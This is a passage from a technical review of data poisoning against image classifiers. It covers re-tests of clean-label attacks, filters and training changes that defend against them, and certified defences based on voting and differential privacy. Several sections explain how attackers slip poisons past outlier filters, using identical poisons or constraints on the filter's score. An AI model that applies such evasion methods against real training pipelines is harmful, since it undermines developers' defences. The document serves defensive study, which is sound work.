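The results for transfer learning are more convincing. The researchers used only targets that every clean network labelled correctly at the end of training. With a frozen extractor, feature collision succeeded against 1.2% of high-scoring targets and 28.4% of low-scoring ones, while Bullseye Polytope succeeded against 49.8% of high-scoring targets and 94.7% of low-scoring ones.

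The measure failed on Tiny ImageNet. With 50 poisons, gradient matching towards one base class succeeded 65.6% of the time against high-scoring images and 25.0% against low-scoring ones, the opposite of the prediction. For the other base class, the rates were 78.1% and 53.1%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, arguing that with 500 training images per class, the networks' predictions are too erratic during training for the score to be informative. But the 2025 version reported the expected pattern with the same network design, target class and budget. For the first base class, its rates were 18.8% for high-scoring images and 81.2% for low-scoring ones. That version used four images per group. The 2026 rates are also multiples of 1/32, which suggests similarly small samples, so either result could be due to chance.

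Poisoning distance helps predict which base class will work. For each target class, Xu and colleagues compared the base classes with the highest and lowest success rates. The distance was smaller for the more successful base class in eight of ten cases, and so was the minimum budget. Both measures predicted the wrong base class for horse targets. The differences in distance were usually smaller than the spread between images, so they only weakly predict whether a single attack will succeed.

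Experiments on simpler models support the same conclusion. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* attacked groups of examples in linear classifiers, excluding groups that the clean classifier already misclassified. Nearly all groups were easy to poison when the two classes overlapped, but vulnerability depended more on the group when the classes were well separated. A group was easier to attack if some model that misclassified it fitted the clean data almost as well as the clean model did. This difference in fit, like poisoning distance, measures how far the model must move from its clean state.

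### Hard targets or easy ones

Xu and colleagues argue that security depends on the worst case, so an attack that works only on easy images does not reflect the real threat. They recommend ranking test images by ergodic prediction accuracy and reporting success rates on the hardest few per cent. This makes sense for an attacker with a fixed target, such as someone who wants a face-recognition system to misidentify one particular person and cannot switch to an easier face.

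An attacker with many acceptable targets can choose an easy one, as Shafahi and colleagues did when they selected aeroplanes that the clean network classified with low confidence. The victim's worst case is therefore an attack on the easiest target. In the tests on dogs, 125 poisons worked better against low-scoring images (95.0%) than 250 did against high-scoring ones (73.8%), so choosing the target can more than halve the number of poisons needed. This advantage is limited because the victim may already be getting the easiest images wrong, and an attacker gains little by causing a mistake that would have happened anyway.

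A test on hard targets is therefore a good way to compare attacks, but it understates the risk from an attacker who can choose the target. Xu and colleagues recommend that defenders protect the easiest targets first. They acknowledge that attackers could use the same scores to find those targets, but consider the added risk small because attackers could already find them by trial and error.

### What the re-tests have in common with the original experiments

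The re-tests use random targets, enforced pixel limits and many more attempts, which the original experiments often lacked. They are not fully independent, because Tom Goldstein, who co-authored the benchmark, also helped to develop feature collision, Convex Polytope and gradient matching. The first two scored low on the benchmark, so bias towards the team's own attacks seems unlikely. Xu and colleagues use the benchmark's selection of attacks, so their results provide little evidence about others.

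Computing time also limits which attacks researchers can re-test. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, Xu and colleagues needed 40 seconds per attack for feature collision, 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope and more than an hour for Convex Polytope, so they left Convex Polytope out. For gradient matching, training a CIFAR-10 network from scratch took up to 1 hour 40 minutes. Neither study includes MetaPoison, and the benchmark's results page lists no attacks beyond the six in the original paper (the four above and two backdoor attacks).

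Both studies keep assumptions that favour the attacker. Xu and colleagues consider only white-box attackers. They also replace clean images with poisons instead of adding poisons to the clean images, which they say makes an attack notably easier. In the benchmark's black-box tests, the attacker still knows which images the victim's extractor was trained on.

The victim models are all older convolutional networks, such as ResNet-18, VGG and MobileNetV2, and the images are small. Neither study tests a vision transformer or a CLIP encoder. Tiny ImageNet, the largest dataset in either study, has the least evidence, with 25 attempts per attack in the benchmark's from-scratch test and apparently four images per group in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

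## Tests of defences that filter data or change training

A developer can remove suspicious images before training, train in a way that makes poisons less effective, or look for damage afterwards. Researchers have tested all three kinds of defence, mostly against attackers who did not know about them. Far fewer tests have used adaptive attackers, who design their poisons to get past a known defence, and defences usually do worse in those tests.

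### Checks on accuracy

The simplest check is to measure accuracy on a validation set, which consists of trusted images that the developer keeps out of training. Scoring each class separately makes class-level poisoning much easier to see. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhao and Lao, accuracy on trucks fell by 51 percentage points, but the average fall across all ten classes was about 5.5 points. A small validation set would be enough to detect the fall on trucks, since the standard error is 4 points with 100 images of a class and an accuracy of 80%.

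The developer also needs a baseline for the score, such as an earlier model's accuracy on the same class. To detect damage to a group smaller than a class, the developer would have to label the validation images by group as well as by class.

Accuracy checks are nearly useless for detecting an attack on one target image. In the dog-and-fish experiment, a successful attack lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points on 1,099 test images. For a classifier with 99.5% accuracy, the standard error on that many images is also about 0.2 points, so a developer could not distinguish the drop from chance variation. The check would reveal the attack only if the validation set included the target and the developer investigated why it was misclassified.

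The papers on class-level attacks suggest other defences without testing them. Zhao and Lao propose checking accuracy or loss periodically, and bagging, which trains several models on different samples of the data and combines their predictions. They warn that both add overhead. Another suggestion is to compare the number of training files and their hash values (short codes computed from a file's contents) with a trusted record. This would reveal changes made after the record was created, but not images that were already poisoned when the developer collected them.

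### Removing outliers

A poison has to differ from clean data in some way to change the model, so developers may try to remove unusual examples before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters of this kind. Each gives every training example a score for how unusual it is and discards the highest-scoring 5% of each class. The score is one of the following:

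- the distance from the centre of the example's class;
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the centres of the two classes;
- the example's loss under a model trained on all the data, including the poisons;
- the distance from a flat subspace that contains most of the variation in the data;
- the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbour.

None of the existing attacks that they tried got past these filters. They then designed attacks that did, using two main ideas.

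The first is to put many poisons in the same place. If an attacker adds six identical poisons, each has five neighbours at a distance of zero, so the last filter lets them through, however far they are from the clean data. Koh and colleagues prove that, for a two-class support vector machine, copies of two different poisons, one for each label, can do as much damage as any larger variety.

The second is to include the filter in the attacker's optimisation. If $s(x,y)$ is the filter's score and $\tau_y$ its threshold for class $y$, the attacker maximises the test error subject to

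$$s(x,y)<\tau_y\quad\text{for every poison }(x,y)$$

Filters based on class centres are easy to evade because a few poisons hardly move the centres and the attacker can work out the thresholds in advance. The loss filter is harder to evade because the loss depends on the model that results from the attack. The attacker first picks decoy weights, which misclassify many test examples but still fit the clean training data fairly well. They then look for poisons that steer training towards those weights and have a low loss under them. If the attack works, the poisons also have a low loss under the final model and pass the filter.

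With poisons equal to 3% of the clean data, and against whichever filter worked best, these attacks raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on Enron, a set of spam and ordinary emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a set of film reviews. An older attack without decoy weights reached only 10% on Enron, because the loss filter stopped it. One of the new attacks was also quick to run, taking 27 seconds to reach an error rate of 17%, whereas an attack based on influence functions took almost five hours.

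The filters protected images better than text. Poisoning raised the error rate from 1% to 8% on a dataset of dogs and fish, and hardly changed it for telling handwritten 1s from 7s. The two filters based on class centres provided most of the protection, and removing the subspace and neighbour filters would have made no difference. The loss filter also regained much of its effectiveness when the attacker guessed the victim's loss function or optimiser wrongly.

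These experiments used linear classifiers and attackers who chose the poisons' labels, knew the clean training data and wanted to raise the overall error rate. The results therefore do not show how well the same filters would stop an adaptive clean-label attack on one image. Two of the three attacks work for any set of test examples, so an attacker could in principle direct them at a chosen class. Zhao and Lao suggest combining such evasion methods with their own attack but did not test the combination.

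*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested outlier filters on poisons made by feature collision and Convex Polytope. The filter based on distance from the class centre found 395 of 800 feature-collision poisons and 509 of 510 Convex Polytope poisons. However, its settings were unusually favourable because it discarded about as many images from each class as there were poisons in the base class (50 for feature collision and 5 for Convex Polytope), a number that a real developer would not know.

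### A filter for one class

Smutny (2025), in *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators*, tested a filter that protects a single valuable class. A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator, which produces artificial images, with a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. For each MNIST digit, Smutny trained a separate discriminator on 1,000 clean images of that digit and used its confidence scores to judge new images with the same label.

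Most discriminators gave mislabelled digits lower scores than correctly labelled ones, though some scores overlapped. The discriminator for 4s gave higher scores to 1s and 9s than to real 4s. For altered images with correct labels, Smutny set the threshold at the average score of clean images. The filter found every altered image once the changes reached 0.2 to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is at least six times the common limit of 8/255. This threshold would also flag about half of clean images if their scores are spread evenly around the average.

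The test used simple alterations, not the class-level attacks of Zhao and Lao or any attack designed to fool the discriminator. Smutny recommends the method only as a first check alongside other defences.

### A vote among neighbours

Feature collision and Convex Polytope place poisons near the target in feature space, where most of the clean images belong to the target's class. Peri and colleagues use this to find the poisons. Their filter, Deep k-NN, works as follows:

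1. Compute the features of every training image with a trained network.
2. For each image, find the $k$ images with the closest features.
3. Count how many of these neighbours carry each label.
4. Discard the image if its own label is not the most common one, or tied for most common.

Suppose the target is an aeroplane and five poisons labelled "frog" surround it. Each poison's four nearest neighbours are the other poisons, and the next nearest are clean aeroplanes. The table shows the vote on one poison.

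| Neighbours counted ($k$) | Votes for frog | Votes for aeroplane | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Kept |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | Kept |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | Kept (tie) |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | Discarded |
| 50 | 4 | 46 | Discarded |

Setting $k$ to more than twice the number of poisons is therefore enough, as long as enough clean images of the target's class are nearby. The developer does not know the number of poisons, so Peri and colleagues recommend a value between one and two times the number of images in the largest class. With larger values, the defence begins to remove too many clean images.

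The filter was tested only on sets of poisons that had succeeded without a defence, and it made every set fail. Against feature collision, with 50 poisons in each set and every layer of the network retrained, it found 799 of 800 poisons and discarded 0.6% of the clean images. Against Convex Polytope, with five poisons among 500 images in each set, it found all 510 poisons and discarded 4.3% of the clean images. Clean accuracy was 74.6% in the first test and 93.9% in the second, about the same as without a defence.

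The single poison in the dog-and-fish experiment would probably lose such a vote too, since its features were very close to those of a fish. The filter could therefore block that attack with little downside, but it needs a network whose features separate the classes well. In both tests, that network had already been trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, which a developer training from scratch would not have.

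The vote also fails if the target's class has too few images. If the training set in the example contained only three aeroplanes, "aeroplane" could never get more than three votes, and the poisons would stay. Peri and colleagues found that protection weakened when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the other classes. Copying its images until the classes were equal in size restored nearly all the protection.

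Aghakhani and colleagues tested the filter against Bullseye Polytope and found the same weakness. When poisons outnumbered images of the target's class, most poisons passed undetected and the attack still worked. Targets that belong to none of the classes, such as the black card in the BlackCard experiments, are also harder to protect because they have no cluster of clean images around them. In one of their tests, the filter stopped the attack completely only when $k$ was above 150, and it then discarded more than 70 images, 45 of them clean.

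An attacker who knows about the filter could therefore choose a target from a small class or add more poisons. Peri and colleagues, several of whom had helped design the two attacks the filter stopped, did not test it against such an attacker. They present their method as a strong baseline that later attacks should try to beat.

### Images with isolated gradients

The neighbour vote is meant to find poisons whose features are unusual for their label. Gradient matching can work without such poisons, so a defence against it may have to use gradients instead. EPIC, which Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman proposed in 2022, groups training images by their gradients and drops the isolated ones during training. It does not need developer-verified images.

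Suppose three clean frog images have the gradients (0.04, −0.03), (0.05, −0.03) and (0.04, −0.02), and a poison labelled "frog" has the gradient (0.04, 0.03). Each clean gradient is within 0.01 of another, but the poison's gradient is 0.05 from its nearest neighbour, so the filter would drop the poison. In principle, an attacker could get past this filter by giving several poisons nearly the same gradient, much as Koh and colleagues evaded the neighbour-distance filter with identical poisons.

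*SAGE* re-tested EPIC and found that it lowered attack success considerably on CIFAR-10 but removed a lot of clean data. When the victim model was trained from scratch, EPIC discarded about 20,000 of the 50,000 images but fewer than 60 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons. Discarding as many images at random would have removed about 200 poisons. EPIC might still have worked if the poisons it removed were the ones that mattered most. On Tiny ImageNet, EPIC discarded about 40% of the images and lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 55.7%, while Bullseye Polytope's success rate stayed at 30%.

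### Cleaning with a few verified examples

*SAGE*, published in October 2026, assumes that an expert has inspected a few training images and confirmed some as clean and others as poisoned. The default set for CIFAR-10 has two clean images from each class and two poisons from the base class, 22 in total. Earlier defences that rely on verified data typically need 100 to 10,000 clean images.

Training a classifier on 22 images would lead to severe overfitting, so the method uses them only for comparison. It first trains a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, to place images of the same class close together. It then measures the similarity $s_j$ between each remaining training image and every verified image $j$, using the cosine of the angle between their features. The image's poison score is

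$$\hat g=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

where $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image. The scale $\tau$, learned along with the extractor, determines how strongly the closest verified images dominate. The method discards an image if its score is at least 0.5.

The table shows two made-up examples with $\tau=13$, in which the base class is frog and each image has a similarity of 0.2 to the 18 verified images from other classes.

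| Image | Similarity to the two verified poisons | Similarity to the two verified clean frogs | Poison score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden poison | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.82 | Discarded |
| Clean frog | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.21 | Kept |

The outcome depends heavily on $\tau$. The paper's appendix gives its value as about 13 in one table and 3.5 in another, for what appears to be the same extractor. At 3.5, the many dissimilar clean images would count for more, so the hidden poison would score only 0.39 and stay in the training data.

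The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and three limits on pixel changes. In every test, it found at least 480 of the poisons on average and removed no more than 2% of the training set. After cleaning, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded at most 5% of the time. The class balance of the clean examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers drew these examples at random instead of equally from each class, the number of clean images wrongly discarded rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200.

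The table compares the defences at a pixel limit of 16. Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean, and in this test it discarded the 1,000 ranked least likely. Confusion Training adds deliberately mislabelled clean images during training, which makes the clean data harder for the network to fit and the poisons easier to identify.

| Defence | Feature collision success | Bullseye Polytope success | Gradient matching success | Gradient-matching poisons found, of 500 | Images discarded in that test | Clean accuracy in that test |
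|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 100% | 95% | – | – | 94.9% |
| Similarity to verified examples | 0% | 0% | 5% | 480 | 897 | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 0% | 10% | 39 | 225 | 90.1% |
| EPIC | 0% | 15% | 5% | 60 | 20,174 | 87.9% |
| Meta-Sift | 25% | 35% | 40% | 51 | 1,000 | 89.5% |
| Confusion Training | 5% | 70% | 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 90.5% |

The success rates for gradient matching are hard to interpret. Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 poisons, yet the success rate fell from 95% to 10%. In *Witches' Brew*, by contrast, gradient matching on ImageNet still worked after the researchers removed a random half of the poisoned data. Deep k-NN discarded less than half a percent of the training images, which should hardly affect accuracy, but accuracy fell by almost five points, and by a similar amount or more with every other defence. This suggests that the defended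 networks were trained differently from the undefended ones, and that this caused part of the fall in both accuracy and attack success.

Each success rate comes from 20 attempts, so even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The number of poisons found is therefore better evidence for the new method than the success rates. The transfer-learning results are easier to trust because accuracy after cleaning stayed between 92.6% and 94.3%, compared with about 94.6% without a defence.

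The method did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisons and reduced Bullseye Polytope's successes from six in 20 to two. Deep k-NN reduced them to four, and there were ten after Meta-Sift's removals. The new method also left some backdoor attacks fairly effective, cutting one's success rate from 91% to 13% but another's only from 94% to 46%.

A bigger practical problem is finding the two verified poisons. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons with altered pixels and correct labels. If 1% of the images were poisoned and an inspector recognised 14% of the poisons, the inspector would have to check about 1,400 images on average to find two. The method also cannot help against an attack with a single poison, because confirming that poison would already solve the problem. The other defences in the comparison were given no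 verified poisons, so the test does not show how much they would gain from the same information.

The paper discusses adaptive attacks but does not test any. An attacker could try to make poisons resemble clean images in the extractor's feature space, but this would be difficult without knowing the extractor's weights or which images the expert had verified. A more promising strategy would be to make the poisons differ from one another, so that two verified examples would not reveal the rest. This might make each poison less effective, but it would require no knowledge of the extractor.

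### Changing the training

All the defences in that comparison look for poisons to remove. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists two other defences against clean-label poisons: training features that small pixel changes cannot easily alter, and purifying the images.

Adversarial training is the best-known way to make features more robust. At each step, the training program looks for the small change to each image that raises the loss most, and then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly:

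$$\min_w\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y;w)$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$ means that no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$. Researchers developed this method to defend against altered test images, but it should also hinder poisoning, because the attacker relies on small pixel changes to move a poison's features.

Peri and colleagues tested adversarial training against Convex Polytope by training the victims' feature extractors on perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels. This stopped 98.6% of the attacks that had succeeded on ordinary networks, but clean accuracy fell from about 94% to 85%. Their neighbour vote stopped every attack with almost no loss of accuracy. The attacker had crafted the poisons on ordinarily trained substitute networks, so some of the protection from adversarial training may have come from the mismatch between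 substitute and victim. An adaptive attacker would use adversarially trained substitutes.

Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training to defend against poisoning. Their method creates poisons during training and adds them to the batches, so that the network learns to resist their effect on other images. This resembles a real poisoning attack more closely than ordinary adversarial training, which changes each image to raise the loss on that image, but simulating attacks throughout training takes extra computation.

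*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* proposes a change to training that needs less computation. It adds as much noise to each training image as it can without much affecting the network's prediction, then adds random noise that varies during training. The noise is meant to disrupt the attacker's precise pixel changes while keeping the features that the network needs to recognise the image.

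Purification has a similar aim but changes the images before training. A generative model trained on natural images reconstructs each training image, which may remove small, unnatural changes. The developer can then train a classifier as usual. Purification may also remove useful detail, and it requires a generative model that has not itself been poisoned. It offers less protection against visible changes, such as an overlay of the target, because the generative model may preserve them as part of the picture.

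The history of adversarial examples is a reason for caution about defences that disrupt the attacker's calculations. Peri and colleagues note that many early defences against these altered test images hid the gradients that attackers used. Stronger attacks worked around this and reduced accuracy to almost zero on most of those defences.

Data augmentation disturbs the attacker's pixel changes in clean-label poisoning. In *Witches' Brew*, it greatly weakened gradient matching, but the attack regained most of its success when the attacker adapted by applying the same transformations while crafting the poisons.

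Stronger augmentation, such as blending pairs of images and their labels, disturbs each poison more. But an attacker can simulate blending or random noise while crafting poisons, and choose pixel changes that work on average over many random draws. Purification is harder to simulate because the attacker must know or approximate the generative model, and computing gradients through it can take a lot of computing time. A convincing test of these defences would give the attacker the training procedure and enough computing time to adapt the poisons to it.

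## Defences that come with a proof

A certificate guarantees that the classifier's label for a particular test image stays the same if an attacker adds or removes at most $\rho$ training examples. Unlike tests of filters and training changes, it also covers attacks within this limit that nobody has tried.

A certified label may still be wrong. If a classifier trained on clean data labels a frog as a ship, a certificate proves only that the attacker cannot change that label. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose labels are certified against a given number of changes to the training data.

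A developer usually has only the data that an attacker may already have poisoned. The proof still helps, because undoing the attacker's changes takes no more changes than making them did. If the label would stay the same after any change to up to ten examples in the data at hand, and the attacker changed no more than ten, then the clean data would have produced the same label.

### A vote among separately trained networks

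Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a method that works with any kind of network:

1. Add up the pixel values of each training image, divide the total by $k$, and use the remainder to assign the image to one of $k$ parts.
2. Train one network on each part.
3. Show the test image to all $k$ networks and return the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, the one that comes first in a fixed order wins.

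The part an image is assigned to depends only on the image itself, so adding a poison does not move any other image to a different part. The poison therefore changes only one part, which affects the one network trained on it and at most one vote.

Suppose 200 networks vote on a test image, 140 for frog and 60 for ship. The worst a poison can do is turn a frog vote into a ship vote, which cuts the lead of 80 by two. After 40 poisons the vote could be tied at 100 each. The certificate therefore covers 40 poisons if frog wins ties and 39 if ship does. In general, if $n_c$ networks vote for the winning class $c$, it covers

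$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes, where the indicator is 1 if class $c'$ would win a tie against $c$. To survive a single poison, the winning label needs a lead of two votes, or three if its rival would win a tie.

Altering an image already in the training set counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part and may add the altered version to another. The 140–60 vote is safe against about 40 added poisons, but only about 20 altered images.

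The proof requires that training on the same part of the data always produces exactly the same network. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images in each part before training and fix the random seed. They also corrected reused code that rescaled images using constants computed from the whole training set. One poison would have changed those constants, slightly altering the input to every network.

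The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each network learns from only $1/k$ of the data. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts, each network trains on about 1,000 images and averages 56% accuracy, while the vote reaches 70%. The vote's accuracy falls to 56% with 250 parts and 45% with 1,000. Undefended networks in other CIFAR-10 experiments reached about 95%, although they were larger than the ones Levine and Feizi used. On traffic signs, an easier task, a vote among 50 networks was 89% accurate. Computing time is a smaller problem, as training 50 CIFAR-10 networks takes about 75 minutes on one graphics card.

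### Finite aggregation

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, obtained larger certificates without giving each network less data. They split the training set into $kd$ small parts and trained $kd$ networks, each on $d$ of the parts. Every part goes to $d$ networks, so a poison can affect the same share of the votes as before, but some of those networks may already vote for the runner-up, and the attacker gains nothing by changing their votes.

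Among the networks that train on part $j$, let $v_j$ be the share that vote for the winner and $u_j$ the share that vote for the runner-up. A poison in that part can reduce the winner's lead, measured as a share of all votes, by at most

$$\frac{1+v_j-u_j}{k}$$

In the original method, the most that each poison can reduce the lead is always $2/k$. Suppose $k=50$ and the vote is 60% to 40%, a lead of 0.2. Each poison can then reduce the lead by at most $2/50$, so the certificate covers five poisons. If the networks trained on each part were also split 60–40, each poison could reduce the lead by at most $1.2/50$, and the certificate would cover eight.

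In practice the parts differ, and the proof must assume that the attacker uses the most damaging parts. With $k=50$ and $d=32$ on CIFAR-10, the finer calculation enlarged the certificates of 38% of test images by an average of 1.2 changes, but it required 1,600 networks instead of 50.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the tests by Wang and colleagues. The first row is ordinary accuracy without an attack.

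| Examples added or removed | Partition aggregation, $k=50$ | Finite aggregation, $k=50$, $d=32$ | Partition aggregation, $k=250$ | Finite aggregation, $k=250$, $d=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.2% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| 1 | 67.9% | 68.9% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 58.1% | 61.3% | – | – |
| 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% | 44.3% | 46.5% |
| 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 34.0% | 37.6% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
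| 50 | 0% | 0% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

The zeros follow from the formulas, because more than 25 changes can overturn even a unanimous vote with $k=50$. A developer who accepts the lower accuracy of the vote gives up little more to protect against a single poison.

### Bagging and random noise

In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved that bagging also provides a certificate, although its random samples can share images. Suppose an attacker alters ten of 50,000 images and each model trains on 1,000 random draws. A sample contains none of the altered images with probability $0.9998^{1000}$, or about 82%. The attacker can therefore influence at most 18% of the votes, so a lead of more than about 36 percentage points cannot be overturned.

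Bagging certificates count an altered image as one change, while partition aggregation counts it as two, which can affect how the methods compare. On MNIST, bagging had a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 altered, added or removed images. Partition aggregation had 86.5% against 200 changes, which is equivalent to 100 altered images. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues compared the methods on added images. With ten poisons, partition aggregation had a certified accuracy of 46%, and bagging had less than 40%. Bagging certificates also have a small probability of error, 0.1% in that comparison, because the developer has to estimate the vote from a limited number of samples.

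All these certificates hold even if the attacker changes an image completely, but clean-label poisons usually change each pixel only slightly. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, tried to make use of these smaller changes by adding random noise to the sampled training images. On MNIST, their certificates were substantially larger than those of bagging when the attacker could move each image by a Euclidean distance of 1, but almost the same at a distance of 2.

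If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the common limit of 8/255 per value allows a Euclidean distance of about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. Rose and Oprea used a distance of only 0.5 in their CIFAR-10 tests of backdoors and of attacks that change both images and labels. The method also takes a lot of computation, as they trained 1,000 models for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for MNIST.

Certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could choose new poisons for every test image. Someone attacking a chosen class must use one set of poisons for all its images, so the real damage may be smaller. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, compute the largest number of predictions that one set of poisons could change at once. For a single poison, Wang and colleagues found only a small difference. With 50 parts, 67.9% of CIFAR-10 test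 images had individual certificates, while accuracy on the whole test set was guaranteed to be at least 68.8%. A developer worried about one class can compute certified accuracy for that class alone to get a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy under attack.

### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect people whose records are in a dataset, by limiting how much any one record can affect the result. A randomised training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any datasets $A$ and $B$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible outcomes,

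$$\Pr[M(A)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(B)\in S]+\delta$$

Let $S$ be the set of models that give the target image the attacker's label, and let $q$ be the probability that training on clean data produces such a model. One poison can raise this probability to at most $e^{\varepsilon}q+\delta$. Applying the inequality $k$ times gives the limit for $k$ poisons:

$$q_k\le e^{k\varepsilon}q+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

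The limit grows exponentially with $k$. The table shows the limit if clean training gives the attacker's label 5% of the time and $\delta$ is small enough to ignore.

| $\varepsilon$ | Limit after one poison | Limit after five poisons | Most poisons with a limit below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 8.2% | 23 |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 61% | 4 |
| 1 | 14% | Over 100% (no use) | 2 |
| 2 | 37% | Over 100% (no use) | 1 |
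| 3 | Over 100% (no use) | Over 100% (no use) | 0 |

These are probabilities over the randomness in training, so a single trained model may still give the wrong label. To certify a fixed label, the developer has to train many models and take the most common answer.

The usual training method is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent. At each step it computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for every image in a random batch, shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, adds them up, and adds random noise:

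$$\tilde g=\sum_i g_i\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)+\sigma C z$$

Here $z$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. A single image can move the sum by at most $C$, however extreme it is, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to distinguish from chance. If a batch contains $k$ poisons whose gradients point the same way, they can move the sum by $kC$, while the noise stays the same. More noise would hide a larger shift, but it would also hide the clean images' contribution and lower accuracy.

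*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) improves the certificates for DP-SGD by using the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$, instead of a single $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair. It also corrects a 2023 analysis by Liu and colleagues, which did not account for the larger shift that several poisons can cause together.

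DP-SGD may also help in cases that no certificate covers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes 2020 experiments in which Hong and colleagues used it against poisoning attacks. Poisoned training produced gradients that were longer than clean ones and pointed in different directions. Clipping reduced the difference in length, and noise reduced the difference in direction. Clipping probably helps less against gradient matching, because that attack optimises the direction of the poisons' gradients and does not need them to be long.

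### Bounds on ordinary training

Other researchers have tried to prove limits on the damage to a single model rather than an ensemble. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang did this in 2017 for linear classifiers trained after outlier removal. The filter restricts where poisons can lie, so they could compute an upper bound on the test error that any permitted set of poisons would cause. As Levine and Feizi point out, this guarantee concerns overall accuracy and assumes that the test data resemble the clean training data. It therefore does not protect a particular target image.

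*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) certified individual predictions, at first only against changed labels. The method takes the consensus of classifiers trained with random label flips. For linear classifiers, the developer can calculate that consensus without training the ensemble.

The more recent *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) covers networks trained by gradient descent. It calculates a region that contains every set of weights the poisoned training could reach. If every set in the region gives the test image the same label, that label is certified.

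Keeping the region small is difficult. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and four training examples with the value 1, each adding $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$ to the loss. The attacker may change one value by up to 0.4. Training starts at zero with a learning rate of 0.1, so after one step the weight lies between 0.36 and 0.44. The simplest approach, interval bounds, takes the extremes of the weight and of its gradient separately at each step. It doesn't account for the link between them: on the same data, a higher weight has a higher gradient, so it rises less at the next step.

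| Training steps | True width of the range of weights | Width of the interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 5.6 |

After ten steps the bound is too wide to be useful, even though the attacker has little real influence. Sosnin and colleagues obtain tighter bounds with mixed-integer programming, a search method that can account for such dependencies. Their certificates are sound, meaning that a certified label is safe, but incomplete, because the method may fail to certify some safe labels.

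*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* describes its method as the first general one that is both sound and complete for unmodified training. If a label is safe within the stated limits, a complete method can prove it. But an exact search has to represent every weight at every training step. For a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights and the 78,000 updates that Schwarzschild and colleagues used, the search would have to represent nearly a trillion values.

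Freezing a pretrained extractor makes the problem much smaller, since only the final layer's weights can change. If the attacker changes only labels, the method of Gupta and colleagues for linear classifiers can then provide a certificate. Their robustness measure, $r$, is the fewest original labels that a linear classifier must get wrong to give the target the attacker's label. If the attacker flips $m$ labels and the trained layer gets $e$ of the resulting labels wrong, it disagrees with at most $m+e$ of the original ones. The target is safe whenever $m+e<r$, and the lower bound they compute can be used in place of $r$. A developer who has only the poisoned labels can compute $r$ from those and check that it exceeds $2m+e$.

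### Voting on a shared extractor

Partition aggregation can also use a frozen extractor and train a separate final layer on each part of the new data. The proof holds for any deterministic training method, so each poison in the new data still changes at most one vote. A feature-collision poison like the one in the dog-and-fish experiment could make one final layer misclassify the target image, but would leave the other layers unchanged.

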